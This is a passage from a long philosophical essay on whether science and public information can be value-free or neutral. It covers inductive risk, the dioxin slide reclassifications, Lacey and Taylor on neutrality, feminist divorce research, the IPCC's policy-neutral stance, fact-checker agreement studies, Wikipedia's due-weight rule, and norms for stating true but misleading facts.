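Kitcher, who argued that science seeks significant truths, objects that scientists go back and forth between the stages of research many times rather than finishing one before starting the next. A toxicologist who finds no effect in mice has to decide whether to try rats, try a higher dose or give up, and the decision depends partly on how much the answer matters to people. Kitcher concludes that no scientist ever works only in the supposedly value-free part of science.

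Betz replies briefly that this conflates deciding what to investigate with inferring the result. If values only help decide detailed questions, such as whether to test rats next, science stays value-free, because the toxicologist's hopes don't affect whether the rats get tumours. If researchers instead use a standard such as a burden of proof to infer the result, Betz counts that standard as an epistemic value, which the value-free ideal allows.

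The reply about detailed questions is convincing. A hundred small choices of question threaten the verdict no more than one big choice does, provided that the toxicologist reports all the answers. The reply about burdens of proof seems too hasty, because someone may demand more proof that a chemical is safe out of fear of poisoning people, which is a moral reason even if it takes the form of a rule about evidence.

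Hicks (2014), in *A New Direction for Science and Values*, describes a case from archaeology where the stages of research are hard to separate. According to the leading accounts of how farming began, women gathered wild plants beforehand and tended crops afterwards, but men invented farming. In one version, the inventors were male shamans who grew plants for rituals. Feminist archaeologists asked why growing plants for rituals would teach anyone more about them than gathering them for food every day, and complained that the accounts left women out when explaining the innovation. They also criticised their colleagues for treating weapons as the most important stone tools and paying less attention to the simple flakes found on house floors.

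Hicks thinks these critics legitimately used feminist values to challenge the standards for accepting a hypothesis. A defender of the value-free ideal could reply that feminism only helped the critics notice a mistake that anyone should recognise. An account that makes an unexplained exception for one step is poor whatever one thinks about women's rights. This reply works well for the shaman case but less well for the tool case, because whether weapons are more important than flakes depends on what someone wants to know about the people who made them.

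### How sure is sure enough?

In 1953 Richard Rudner gave an argument against value-free science that doesn't depend on anyone choosing which facts to look at. In outline:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
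5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake *inductive risk*. If scientists wrongly accept that a drug is safe, some patients will die of its side effects. If they wrongly reject it, others will die for lack of treatment. Let p be the probability that the drug is safe, A the harm of wrongly accepting it and R the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Accepting it has the lower expected harm if

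(1 − p) × A < p × R, which is the same as p > A / (A + R).

If wrongly accepting a drug as safe would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, scientists should be more than 90% sure that it is safe before accepting it. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, anything over 50% is enough. Two scientists who agree that the probability is 80% can therefore disagree about whether to accept the drug, because they weigh the mistakes differently. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that institutions already make such judgements. An emergency room would rather treat many people who aren't having a heart attack than send home one who is, while a criminal court would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one.

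Inductive risk is a different problem from selection. The two scientists have the same question and the same evidence, and they would still disagree if they had left nothing out. People would still have to choose which facts to mention even if every fact were certain. The values in Rudner's argument also affect only what the scientists do with the 80% figure, not whether the evidence supports it.

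Richard Jeffrey used this last point against Rudner in 1956. He denied step 1, arguing that scientists should only work out how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to act on it. He added that scientists couldn't adjust their standards to the consequences of a mistake anyway, because people use the same law of physics for many purposes, and a mistake could be harmless in one and deadly in another.

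Hoyningen-Huene objects that scientists also have to act on hypotheses in their own work. Biologists who set out to decipher the genetic code had to take for granted that genes are made of DNA. Before a chemist runs an experiment that might explode, how sure they need to be that it won't depends on whether an explosion would destroy a flask or the whole laboratory.

Isaac Levi agreed that scientists accept hypotheses, but argued in 1960 that the standards of their profession determine when they should. In many fields, for example, researchers reject the hypothesis that a treatment has no effect if results like theirs would occur less than 5% of the time were it true. A researcher who follows this rule needn't consider who might get hurt. But the profession had to choose the rule, and may have weighed the harm of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis against the harm of wrongly accepting one. Levi's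 reply therefore defends the neutrality of individual scientists better than that of science as a whole.

Hoyningen-Huene argues that worrying about the consequences doesn't lower science's existing standards of objectivity, and can even raise them. This fits the chemist's case, since fear of an explosion is a reason to check more carefully. The argument is harder to apply when either mistake could hurt people, because demanding more proof that a chemical is dangerous makes it more likely that a dangerous one will be missed.

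### Counting tumours in rats

Jeffrey's reply assumes that scientists can at least gather their evidence without weighing the consequences of mistakes. Douglas disagrees, citing a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that was finished in 1978. Researchers gave three groups of rats different doses for two years and kept a fourth group for comparison, then examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had had liver cancer.

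The slides had not changed, but some were hard to classify. An expert who calls every doubtful slide cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needless and expensive regulation, while one who calls them all healthy will make it look safer, which may leave people exposed to a poison. One of the later evaluations, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

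The following figures are invented, but they show how much can depend on the doubtful slides:

| | Clear tumours | Doubtful slides | Rate if doubtful slides don't count | Rate if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rats given dioxin | 10 | 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 rats given none | 2 | 4 | 4% | 12% |
| Difference | | | 16 points | 28 points |

The experts could classify the slides without knowing which rats had received dioxin, which would stop them from favouring one group. But they would still have to decide how strictly to classify them, and the apparent effect of dioxin is 16 points under one rule and 28 under the other. They have to make this choice before anyone can report a probability.

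Experts who give each slide the label that is more likely to be correct are treating the two mistakes as equally bad, according to the formula above. A defender of the ideal could suggest this rule because it concerns only accuracy, not anyone's health. But Douglas thinks scientists have no right to assume the mistakes are equally bad when they can foresee the consequences, because we call other people reckless if they ignore the likely results of their mistakes. Scientists could claim an exemption if the search for truth outweighed everything else, but society restricts experiments on people and cancels expensive projects such as the American superconducting supercollider. They could also claim an exemption if somebody else took over the responsibility, but an outsider would have to follow the research closely enough to judge each slide.

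### Can scientists hedge until the values drop out?

Betz thinks Rudner and Douglas overlook that scientists can hedge their answers when the evidence is uncertain. Their argument applies only if scientists give plain answers, such as "dioxin causes cancer at this dose". Scientists can instead report both columns of the table, or say "if we count the doubtful slides, the difference is 28 points". That sentence is true whether or not anyone ought to count them. A regulator can then decide how cautious to be and answer to voters for that decision.

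Douglas had already considered the suggestion that scientists should just state how uncertain they are. An estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, so someone has to make another value judgement about whether it is accurate enough. Estimating the uncertainty of that estimate raises the same problem.

Betz replies that the regress stops if scientists keep weakening their claims. "The risk is 3%" may be badly wrong, but "we can't rule out a risk of 3%" is safer, and "we don't know how large the risk is" may be as certain as the claim that Africa is larger than Australia. That could conceivably be wrong, but nobody plans for the possibility. Scientists therefore only need to hedge until their claims are as reliable as the ordinary facts everyone relies on. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives its authors similar rules.

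This seems to be a good answer to the regress, but the weaker a statement is, the less it may help someone who has to decide. "It is possible that dioxin harms people at low doses" was presumably true before anyone tested dioxin on rats. Betz points out that a possibility can still matter, for example to someone who wants to avoid the worst case. But a regulator with fifty suspect chemicals and the money to deal with five needs to know more than that all fifty might be harmful.

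Hedging also brings back the problem of selection. If a study involves ten choices like the one about doubtful slides, each with two reasonable options, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions of the result, about as many as the immigration teams produced. Nobody will read them all, so the scientists have to decide which doubts to mention. They could report the range from lowest to highest, but they would still have to decide which options were reasonable enough to include. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or ability to find every uncertainty, but he considers this a practical obstacle to approaching the ideal, not a reason to abandon it.

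### Impartial results that help only some people

Hugh Lacey thinks that arguments about value-free science run three ideals together. Lacey, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Is Science Value Free?*, defines them roughly as follows:

- *Impartiality*: scientists accept a theory about some domain if, and only if, it does very well by epistemic values in relation to the right data, according to the most rigorous standards available.
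- *Neutrality*: whatever viable set of values people hold, they can find accepted theories that help them to put those values into practice.
- *Autonomy*: scientists pursue impartiality and neutrality without interference from outside values.

The Stanford encyclopedia explains Lacey's neutrality in terms of what theories assert, but this definition concerns whom they can help. A theory can therefore have neutral content and still fail Lacey's test. In *Science and values*, Lacey concludes that impartiality is a sound ideal, that science normally lacks neutrality, and that nobody can successfully defend autonomy.

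Impartiality can survive without the other two because of what Lacey calls a research *strategy*, which determines the kinds of theory scientists will consider and the kinds of data they will collect. In an interview in *Hugh Lacey’s Model to Analyze the Relationship between Values and Scientific Endeavor* (Meckien, 2014), Lacey applies this idea to genetically modified crops. Molecular biologists can show impartially that a new gene makes a plant resistant to a weedkiller, and even a farmer who hates agribusiness has no reason to doubt it. But they learn little from this strategy about how the crop will affect a village's economy, or whether other ways of farming could feed as many people. The results are more useful to the companies that sell the seeds than to people who want small farms that don't need them. Lacey accepts the biologists' findings but wants other strategies to be funded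 too.

On this account, a true finding can also lead to an unsupported conclusion. If hardly anyone has studied a crop's risks, "the gene works" may be well established while "the crop poses no serious risk" is not. Lacey thinks claims like the second are likely to fall short of impartiality.

The rat liver slides remain a problem for Lacey's defence of impartiality. Hicks reports that Lacey separates *accepting* a theory from *endorsing* it, and assigns endorsement to the later stage, when people use results. A regulator can then act on the hypothesis that dioxin is dangerous before the evidence is good enough for scientists to accept it. But the distinction doesn't settle how a pathologist should classify a doubtful slide, and scientists need those classifications to decide whether to accept the hypothesis.

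### Does an explanation of politics favour a kind of government?

Lacey's examples concern what people can do with a theory. In *Neutrality in Political Science*, the philosopher Charles Taylor argues that a theory of politics can also support a view about which societies are good. He admits that single findings don't do this. The finding that French workers tended to vote Communist pleased some people and dismayed others, but it supported neither group's values. But political scientists also want to know *why* the workers voted Communist, and for that they need a framework, a view about which kinds of fact explain political events. To explain Senator Joseph McCarthy's anti-Communist campaigns, for example, they might look at the personalities of Americans, at a newly rich group that felt excluded, or at the country's new position in the world.

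A framework also sets out the ways societies can differ. Taylor's main example is *Political Man*, by the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset. According to Lipset, rich and poor will always have conflicting interests, and if a society seems to have no such conflict, some group has probably lost the power to make itself heard. Taylor thinks this leaves three main possibilities: classes fight so bitterly that only a despot can keep order, a minority quietly rules an unorganised majority, or classes compete peacefully in a democracy. Anyone who accepts these as the options will find it hard not to prefer democracy. Lipset called this preference a premise of the book, but Taylor thinks it results from the framework's "value slope".

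Taylor distinguishes two ways one could still reject democracy. Someone might *override* the case for peace because they believe violent societies produce better art, while admitting that peace is good in other respects. Someone else might *undermine* the case for peace by arguing that lasting peace is impossible, because peaceful societies stagnate and then collapse into something worse. But this argument also changes the framework, since Lipset didn't include stagnation among the forces that shape societies.

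An obvious objection is that Taylor has assumed, without saying so, that it is good to satisfy human needs, and that Lipset's theory can't show which society is better without this premise. Taylor answers that nobody needs to add the premise, because if something meets a human need, that is always some reason to call it good. Someone who opposes wider medical care might say that it costs too much, and we would understand. If they said only that too many people would be dressed in white, we would wonder whether they were judging it to be bad or just expressing a dislike of doctors. Taylor adds that the needs are already part of the framework, since political scientists can't explain what people do without some idea of what they want.

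Even if Taylor is right about this, the value-free ideal may survive. The ideal is that values shouldn't influence whether scientists accept a theory, and Taylor's argument is about what follows once they have accepted it. Elizabeth Anderson points out in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* (2004) that a theory could be accepted on impartial grounds and still support some value judgements more than others. If class conflict really is permanent, that is bad news for anyone who hopes for a classless society, but it isn't evidence that Lipset was biased. A Marxist who disagrees can look for evidence that such conflict can end.

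The needs that explain behaviour may not always be the ones that matter morally. A desire for revenge may explain a civil war well, but it is at most a weak reason to think that revenge is good. Taylor allows that other considerations can override the framework's value slope, but the more often they do, the less the framework determines what is good. Hammersley (2017) defends Weber's proposal that social science should aim at value neutrality, and argues that most people who reject it have misunderstood it.

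Taylor's argument gives political scientists a reason to be careful. If they know which framework favours the society they prefer, they may be tempted to adopt it for that reason. Taylor agrees that they should try to avoid such bias, and thinks knowing that their values are at stake helps them do so.

### Feminist research on divorce

Anderson asks how researchers can use moral and political values without deciding the result in advance. Her example is *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. Their feminist values affected nearly every stage of the research.

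Values influenced the research from the start, through the choice of question. People who regard a married couple with children as the ideal family tend to ask whether divorce does harm, and compare divorced families with married ones. Stewart's team objected that this comparison can't separate the effects of a divorce from those of the bad marriage before it. Anderson likens it to judging hospitals by whether people inside them are healthier than people outside. Stewart's team also believed that different lives suit different people, so they asked how families differed in coping with divorce and how this changed over time.

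A researcher who thinks of divorce as a trauma will look for damage. Stewart's team thought of it as a loss that could also be an opportunity for growth, so they looked for both. They recorded such things as income and illness, and also asked people how they felt about their lives. Seventy per cent of the women said their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had less money but were pleased to have control of it.

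The team's values then influenced the analysis. The team expected people to differ, so it looked beyond averages. On average, children who were good at seeing other people's points of view seemed to cope no better or worse than others, but this hid a difference between families. The skill went with better adjustment when the parents fought a lot and with worse adjustment when they didn't, perhaps because a perceptive child whose parents never fight can't see why they divorced.

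Yet the findings didn't always suit the team. Some children seemed to do worse when their fathers visited regularly. The researchers disliked this result, so they examined it further and found that the trouble arose when the parents were still fighting, because each visit led to another argument. They realised they had been harder on an unwelcome finding than on welcome ones. To treat both kinds alike, they went back to a result that feminists would like, that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. This held for mothers who had worked before the divorce, but those who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job afterwards.

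Anderson's test is that values must not drive an inquiry to a predetermined conclusion. She uses it to separate three things that people call bias. A study may reveal only some aspects of its subject, which is unavoidable. It may be more likely to find evidence for one side of a controversy, which makes it less useful but not illegitimate. Or someone may have rigged it to confirm a hypothesis, which is never acceptable. On this test, the problem with the psychologist Judith Wallerstein's work on divorce is that she drew her sample from people in a clinic, who were likely to be coping badly, not that she thought of divorce as a loss. Stewart's team drew its sample from court records of divorces.

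Anderson thinks that the right values can make research better. Mills (2006), in *Comments on Anderson*, notes that this goes further than earlier feminist arguments, which said only that values inevitably play some part in choosing theories. In a study of divorce, the research team's respect for what divorced women said about their own lives led it to evidence that a researcher who counted only incomes would have missed.

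The test fits the definition of bearing, since a study that was bound to report growth after divorce, whether or not it occurred, would not be evidence of growth. Stewart's study passes the test, but it violates the usual version of the value-free ideal because contextual values helped decide what evidence to gather. It need not violate the narrower version that Menon and Stegenga defend, which applies only to inference from the evidence. So the study is a reason to prefer the narrower version.

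But passing the test doesn't make a finding strong. The 70% figure could have been lower, but it doesn't show by itself that divorce caused the improvement, since many people who stay married may also think that their personalities have improved over the years. Digging into subgroups has its own danger. If researchers check twenty unrelated subgroups for an effect that doesn't exist, using the 5% rule, the chance that at least one will seem to show it is

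1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Treating welcome and unwelcome findings alike, as Stewart's team tried to do, removes one reason for favouring a side, but it doesn't remove these accidents. Other researchers would have to look for the same patterns in new families.

The test also applies to only one study at a time. If every study of divorce looked only for losses, each could be open to finding none, but readers would still learn nothing about gains. The public would get filtered evidence even if no researcher had rigged anything. Lacey's proposal to fund a variety of strategies addresses this problem better than a rule for individual researchers can.

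Hicks also asks whether it matters which values researchers hold. He thinks that feminist values influenced archaeology legitimately and that commercial values influenced drug research illegitimately, and that philosophers need ethics as well as the theory of knowledge to explain why. Of the articles on the antidepressant Zoloft that came out between 1998 and 2000, he reports, 55 came from a single company that prepares papers for drug manufacturers, and only 41 were written by their authors in the traditional way. If a manufacturer pays for articles on the understanding that they will favour its drug, they fail Anderson's test, whatever we think of the profit motive. But a manufacturer that wanted only to make money would pass if it tested its drug fairly and published whatever it found, while a feminist who withheld an unwelcome result about working mothers would fail.

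## What can neutrality mean in public argument?

Few people read studies of divorce or antidepressants themselves. Most rely on organisations that summarise research, check politicians' claims or report the news, and many of these organisations promise to be neutral. That neutrality may concern the content of what they publish, how they select it, its effect on the audience, or the procedure they follow. A procedure is neutral if its rules apply in the same way whichever side benefits.

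### Neutral about climate policy

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate change research for the world's governments. In *Policy Relevance and Neutrality*, Mahony quotes the panel's description of its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown think the claim to neutrality is badly misleading. They argue that misunderstandings of it have harmed the panel's work and reputation, though they think the claim can also have a defensible meaning.

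"Policy-neutral" can mean, modestly, that the panel leaves the choice of policy to governments. Mahony, citing Havstad and Brown, describes the panel as telling people that something needs to be done and what their options are, but not which to choose. The term is easily misunderstood because it might also suggest that values play no part in the reports, or that the reports don't make any policy look better than another. Values do play a part, because the authors have to decide which dangers to assess and how much evidence is enough, which raises the problem of inductive risk. The reports can also affect how policies look, since a finding that burning coal warms the planet makes a plan to burn more coal look worse to almost everyone.

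When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports how to limit warming, it isn't neutral between acting and doing nothing. But nearly every government agreed in a 1992 treaty to the aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, so the panel can report what would achieve that aim without choosing the aim itself. Someone who thinks a target of 2°C is foolish can still accept a correct estimate of how fast emissions would have to fall to meet it.

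Climate scientists who have worked on the panel's reports seem to feel this tension themselves. Those Gundersen (2020) interviewed for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* accepted the value-free ideal as a goal, both in advising policymakers and in speaking publicly. Yet Gundersen found that ideal hard to reconcile with their views about scientists' moral responsibility and their aim of being relevant to policy. In *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad argue that a public institution such as science has to trade authority against autonomy. Claiming neutrality may be tempting because it seems to avoid this trade by letting scientists guide policy without giving politicians a reason to interfere.

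The panel's "burning embers" diagram shows how hard it is to keep facts and policy apart. The diagram, which first appeared in the 2001 report, uses blurred colours to show how risks grow as the planet warms. Its creators wanted to estimate the risks and let policymakers decide which counted as "dangerous". A reviewer for the US government objected that even suggesting there was enough evidence to judge this came close to prescribing a policy. Other reviewers thought the diagram showed the danger starting too late. A draft of a later version had lines at 1.5°C and 2°C, which the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing to make the diagram look scientifically neutral. Removing them would have made it harder for governments to compare the estimates of risk with their own targets, without changing any of the estimates.

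Mahony concludes that scientists and governments have to keep negotiating the boundary between relevance and neutrality. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, explains that all 195 governments must approve every word of each IPCC report's summary for policymakers. In 2014 they couldn't agree on parts of the summary about cutting emissions, so those parts were left out, according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014). This procedure is neutral between governments because each has the same veto, but the resulting selection of facts isn't neutral, since it tends to leave out whatever any government finds embarrassing.

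The panel can also favour some policies through the futures it describes. Many of the scenarios in its 2014 report met their targets by relying on a largely unproven technology that burns plants for energy and buries the carbon dioxide. The report didn't recommend the technology, but some governments have since put it into their plans. Mahony describes the worry that the panel, in trying to map the options, narrowed them to those that were feasible in economic models.

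CICERO's *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations* raises a related problem about a more recent report. Its headline figures, such as how much emissions should fall by 2030, come from a database of scenarios, and some models contributed far more of these than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model supplies 80 of 100 scenarios, which call for an average cut of 30%, while two other models supply ten each, with average cuts of 50% and 55%. The average over all scenarios is

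0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.1 × 55 = 34.5%,

but if each model counts equally, it is

(30 + 50 + 55) / 3 = 45%.

Both sums are correct, as with the baskets of goods, but few governments would knowingly base a target on which team of modellers had submitted the most scenarios.

### One statement or four?

Fact-checkers investigate claims by politicians and others, then publish verdicts such as "true" or "mostly false". In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticise them for rating predictions before the events have happened, and for treating a statement containing several facts as a single fact. Uscinski and Butler think these habits come from assuming that facts are never ambiguous, which leads fact-checkers to see any politician who disagrees with them as a liar.

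A fact-checker's verdict can depend on how they divide a statement into claims. Suppose a politician says that crime rose in Leeds, Hull and York because of the government's policies. Crime did rise in all three cities, but the policies didn't cause it. A fact-checker who counts one claim about crime and one about its cause can call the statement half true. One who counts each city separately can call it three-quarters true. One who thinks the politician's only point was to blame the government can call it false.

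This problem is common. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (2021) examined a random sample of 858 verdicts by PolitiFact, a leading American fact-checker, and found that 279 gave a single rating to a statement containing several claims. It concluded that PolitiFact did well in general. A fact-checker can largely solve the problem by rating each claim separately, though readers may then miss having a single verdict. The complaint about predictions may apply to some fact-checkers more than others. An article from RJI, a journalism institute, based on interviews at PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post, reports that neither opinions nor predictions are suitable for checking.

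Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replies that Uscinski and Butler sampled selectively, as they accuse fact-checkers of doing, because they took their examples from several organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She adds that some of their criticisms rest on anecdotes, and reports a study in which fact-checkers largely agreed with one another. She also thinks fact-checking has an important role as long as some deception is unambiguous.

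Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answers that fact-checkers could agree just as easily because they share political biases as because they all have access to the truth. Their agreement is therefore not conclusive, but it should still increase our confidence in them at least a little, because frequent contradictions would have been a good reason to distrust them.

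### One contradiction in 749

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, another American fact-checker, using far more cases than earlier studies. From January 2016 to August 2022, Snopes published 11,639 fact-checks and PolitiFact 10,710. A computer program looked for pairs that dealt with the same claim in slightly different words. It found a match for only 749 of Snopes's claims, or 6.4%. The two organisations gave identical ratings in 521 of these cases and different ones in 228. Lee and colleagues then read the 228 cases to find out why:

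| Reason for the different ratings | Cases |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 |
| The fact-checkers focused on different things | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but a key detail differed | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction came from different readings of a statement by the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" caught committing voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American.

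This is impressive agreement, but the 59 cases with different focuses matter too. In one of them, both organisations looked into a rumour that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, and both found that members' salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim false, but PolitiFact rated it only mostly false, because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. The two organisations agreed on every fact but disagreed about whether the office budgets were relevant. Lee and colleagues reasonably don't count this as a contradiction, so their figure of one contradiction measures agreement on the facts but not on which facts matter.

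Agreement on verdicts also can't show that the claims were chosen fairly. Suppose two parties have each made 100 false claims, and a fact-checker examines 40 from one party and 10 from the other. All 50 verdicts are correct, and a rival organisation checks the same claims and agrees. A reader who counts the verdicts will still conclude that one party makes four times as many false claims as the other. The fact-checker's selection has filtered the evidence, and checking the verdicts again won't reveal that.

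Most of the claims in the comparison had no match. Some of this mismatch is harmless, because Snopes investigates many internet rumours while PolitiFact concentrates on politicians. But sometimes the choice of topic is controversial. In an earlier study that Lee and colleagues describe, three fact-checkers agreed that the climate was changing but disagreed about the national debt. Only PolitiFact had checked claims about the influence of racism.

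Fact-checkers openly select the claims they check rather than sampling at random. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that Full Fact, a British organisation, and others look for claims worth checking, such as those that could harm people's lives. They also don't publish every investigation, which skews their published work towards claims that turned out false or misleading. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 8.0% of verdicts from 39 professional organisations found a claim to be true. By contrast, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to verify posts, about half of those posts were accurate.

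It makes sense for fact-checkers to spend their time on doubtful claims, just as doctors spend theirs on people who feel ill. But this selection makes a fact-checker's archive unsuitable for estimating how often a party lies, just as a doctor's waiting room is unsuitable for estimating how many people in the town are ill. To support comparisons between parties, fact-checkers could also check a random sample of each party's statements. They would then have to decide whether to sample from all statements equally or give more weight to the ones that reached more people.

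X's Community Notes, a system in which users attach corrections to posts, is designed to counter shared bias. It generally shows a note only if people who have tended to disagree in the past rate it as helpful. This protects against a shared political slant better than agreement between two newsrooms does. But contributors still choose which posts to write about, and *Fact-check?* found that they tended to choose inaccurate posts.

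### Equal time and due weight

Journalists have often tried to be neutral by giving roughly equal space to both sides of a dispute. This is called *false balance* when one side has much better evidence than the other, because readers may take equal space as a sign of equal support.

In 2004 Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff published a study of 636 articles about global warming from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes could explain it. Another 35% emphasised the human contribution but still presented both views. Only about 6% presented the human contribution alone, and a similar share presented only doubts about it.

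Counting articles like this can show that coverage was balanced, but not that the balance was false. In 1990 the IPCC thought that scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally. An article from 1989 that gave both views equal space may therefore have been a fair summary of the evidence. The same article would have been much harder to defend in 2002, when the evidence was much stronger. A rule of equal space can't adjust to such changes. It also requires someone to decide how many sides there are, and a dispute about taxes may have two or ten.

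Wikipedia has a different rule. Under its neutral point of view policy, editors should represent each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many editors or members of the public hold it. Wikipedia's article on the Earth therefore gives no space to modern belief in a flat earth, though other articles describe it.

This rule is attractive mainly because people who disagree about a subject can still apply it. A socialist and a libertarian may never agree on whether a minimum wage costs jobs, but they are much more likely to agree on what the leading textbooks say about it. Editors can then report that economists disagree, and which view is more common, without taking a position.

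However, someone has to decide which sources are reliable. Wikipedia's editors do this by discussing each source until they reach a rough consensus. They consider, for example, whether a publication has a reputation for checking facts and correcting mistakes. In 2017, editors of the English edition decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable and that they should mostly stop citing it. Readers who trust the *Mail* more than its critics are unlikely to find this decision neutral, especially since the paper's reputation depends partly on what other newspapers have written about it.

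Editors can partly answer this objection by going back to claims that both sides can check, as Priestley and Lavoisier did. The *Mail*'s admirers and critics can both check whether it quoted people correctly, or whether a court case ended as it reported. If a newspaper often gets such things wrong, people have reason to distrust it whatever their politics. It is harder to find a test that doesn't depend on politics for a newspaper that gets every quotation right but chooses them badly.

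The rule also makes Wikipedia repeat its sources' mistakes and omissions. In April 2020, an editor who gave each view its due weight would probably have let the WHO's denial of airborne spread dominate the article. The gingerbread seller could hardly have appeared in an article until a historian mentioned him. Wikipedia accepts this because the alternative is to let anonymous volunteers decide when the experts are wrong, and readers would have no way of knowing which of those decisions were right.

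### The blue-eyed murderers

People also argue about whether someone should say a true thing at all, or what they should add when they do. Chris Leong (2018), in *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms*, follows the blogger John Nerst in distinguishing two sets of expectations. Under *decoupling norms*, people are entitled to have a claim considered in isolation, whatever its implications. Under *contextualizing norms*, a responsible speaker takes account of certain implications before making the claim. According to Nerst, contextualizers suspect decouplers of lacking empathy, while decouplers suspect contextualizers of being biased and unable to think clearly.

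In Leong's original example, blue-eyed people commit murders at twice the rate of everyone else. A decoupler thinks it is unreasonable to object if someone simply states this fact. A contextualizer worries that stating it will create a stigma around blue-eyed people, almost none of whom have murdered anyone, and wants the speaker at least to add a disclaimer. Leong thinks that either norm can be taken too far and that choosing well between them requires wisdom, but wants society to preserve some places where people can discuss claims in isolation.

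In *Relevance Norms; Or, Gricean Implicature Queers the Decoupling/Contextualizing Binary*, Zack Davis disagrees with this way of dividing people. Davis argues that nearly everyone expects speakers to consider *some* context, and that the real dispute is about which context is relevant. The argument relies on the philosopher H. P. Grice's account of how people can mean more than they literally say. Grice thought that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate by saying as much as is needed, no more, and only what is relevant. Listeners use this expectation to work out what a speaker means but hasn't said, which Grice called an *implicature*.

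For example, someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" implies that they didn't eat all of them, because otherwise they would have said so. The sentence is still literally true if they ate every one. Or suppose a guest asks where the washing machine is, and the host, who knows it is broken, says only that it is by the stairs. The answer is true, but it implies that the guest can wash clothes.

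In the essay, Della tells her aunt Judith that she is looking forward to a third date with a man who has beautiful blue eyes. Judith asks if she is sure about going, because blue-eyed people commit murders at twice the usual rate. Davis guesses that the man's eye colour might raise Della's risk of being murdered from one in a million to one in 500,000. Della has also learned much more about him from their first two dates than from his eye colour. Judith's statistic is true, but by mentioning it she implies that it is a reason to worry, and it isn't much of one.

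The same statistic can be a good answer to a different question. If someone making a film about murderers in prison is asked why so many of them have blue eyes, it is hard to see how they could answer without it. Suppose that 10% of the population have blue eyes. Their share of the murderers should then be

(0.10 × 2) / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 18%.

This explains why the filmmaker meets nearly twice as many blue-eyed murderers as one might expect, but it is still true that hardly any blue-eyed people are murderers.

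Davis admits to having no general account of what makes a fact relevant. The distinction between bearing and materiality supplies part of one. The man's eye colour bears slightly on whether Della is in danger. But a risk of one in 500,000 is too small to affect whether she should go, so it isn't material to her decision, just as a damp patch that is cheap to repair isn't material to someone buying a house.

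Grice's account also explains what a disclaimer does. Speakers can cancel an implicature, as in "I ate some of the cookies, and in fact I ate them all." Similarly, the filmmaker could add that the risk from any particular blue-eyed person is tiny. Asking for that disclaimer is reasonable if listeners would otherwise draw the wrong conclusion. Davis worries that people will derail discussions they dislike by demanding one disclaimer after another. One way to test a demand is to ask whether the same person would make it about a similar statistic on brown-eyed people.

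Davis's examples involve one speaker, one listener and one question, so it is fairly easy to see what is relevant. In public, a statement reaches people with different questions. If a clip of the filmmaker's answer spreads online without the question, someone may remember it when deciding whether to hire a blue-eyed applicant. The filmmaker answered the question well and could hardly have written a disclaimer for every possible viewer. But contextualizers are right that some misunderstandings are easy to foresee, and that ignoring them can be careless.

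### Can a rule stop people misleading with the truth?

In *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, the blogger Scott Alexander applies a similar idea to the news. He argues that news organisations rarely make up facts, but often mislead people by reporting true facts without the context that would change their meaning. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, newspapers reported that flu had killed far more people than the new virus. This was true at the time, but it gave readers a very poor idea of what would happen next.

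Alexander thinks this is true even of Infowars, an American website known for conspiracy theories. The site claimed that nobody had died in the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook elementary school, and pointed out that the FBI's crime statistics listed no murders in the town that year. The statistics did list none, because they relied on reports from local police and the state police had investigated the shooting.

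He concludes that no neutral rule, such as "ban false statements", can get rid of misinformation. Someone has to judge which true facts are important and which sources deserve trust, and he thinks these judgements are as subjective as any other opinion about the news. The study of vaccine stories on Facebook fits his argument, since accurate stories may have put more people off the vaccine than the ones fact-checkers had flagged.

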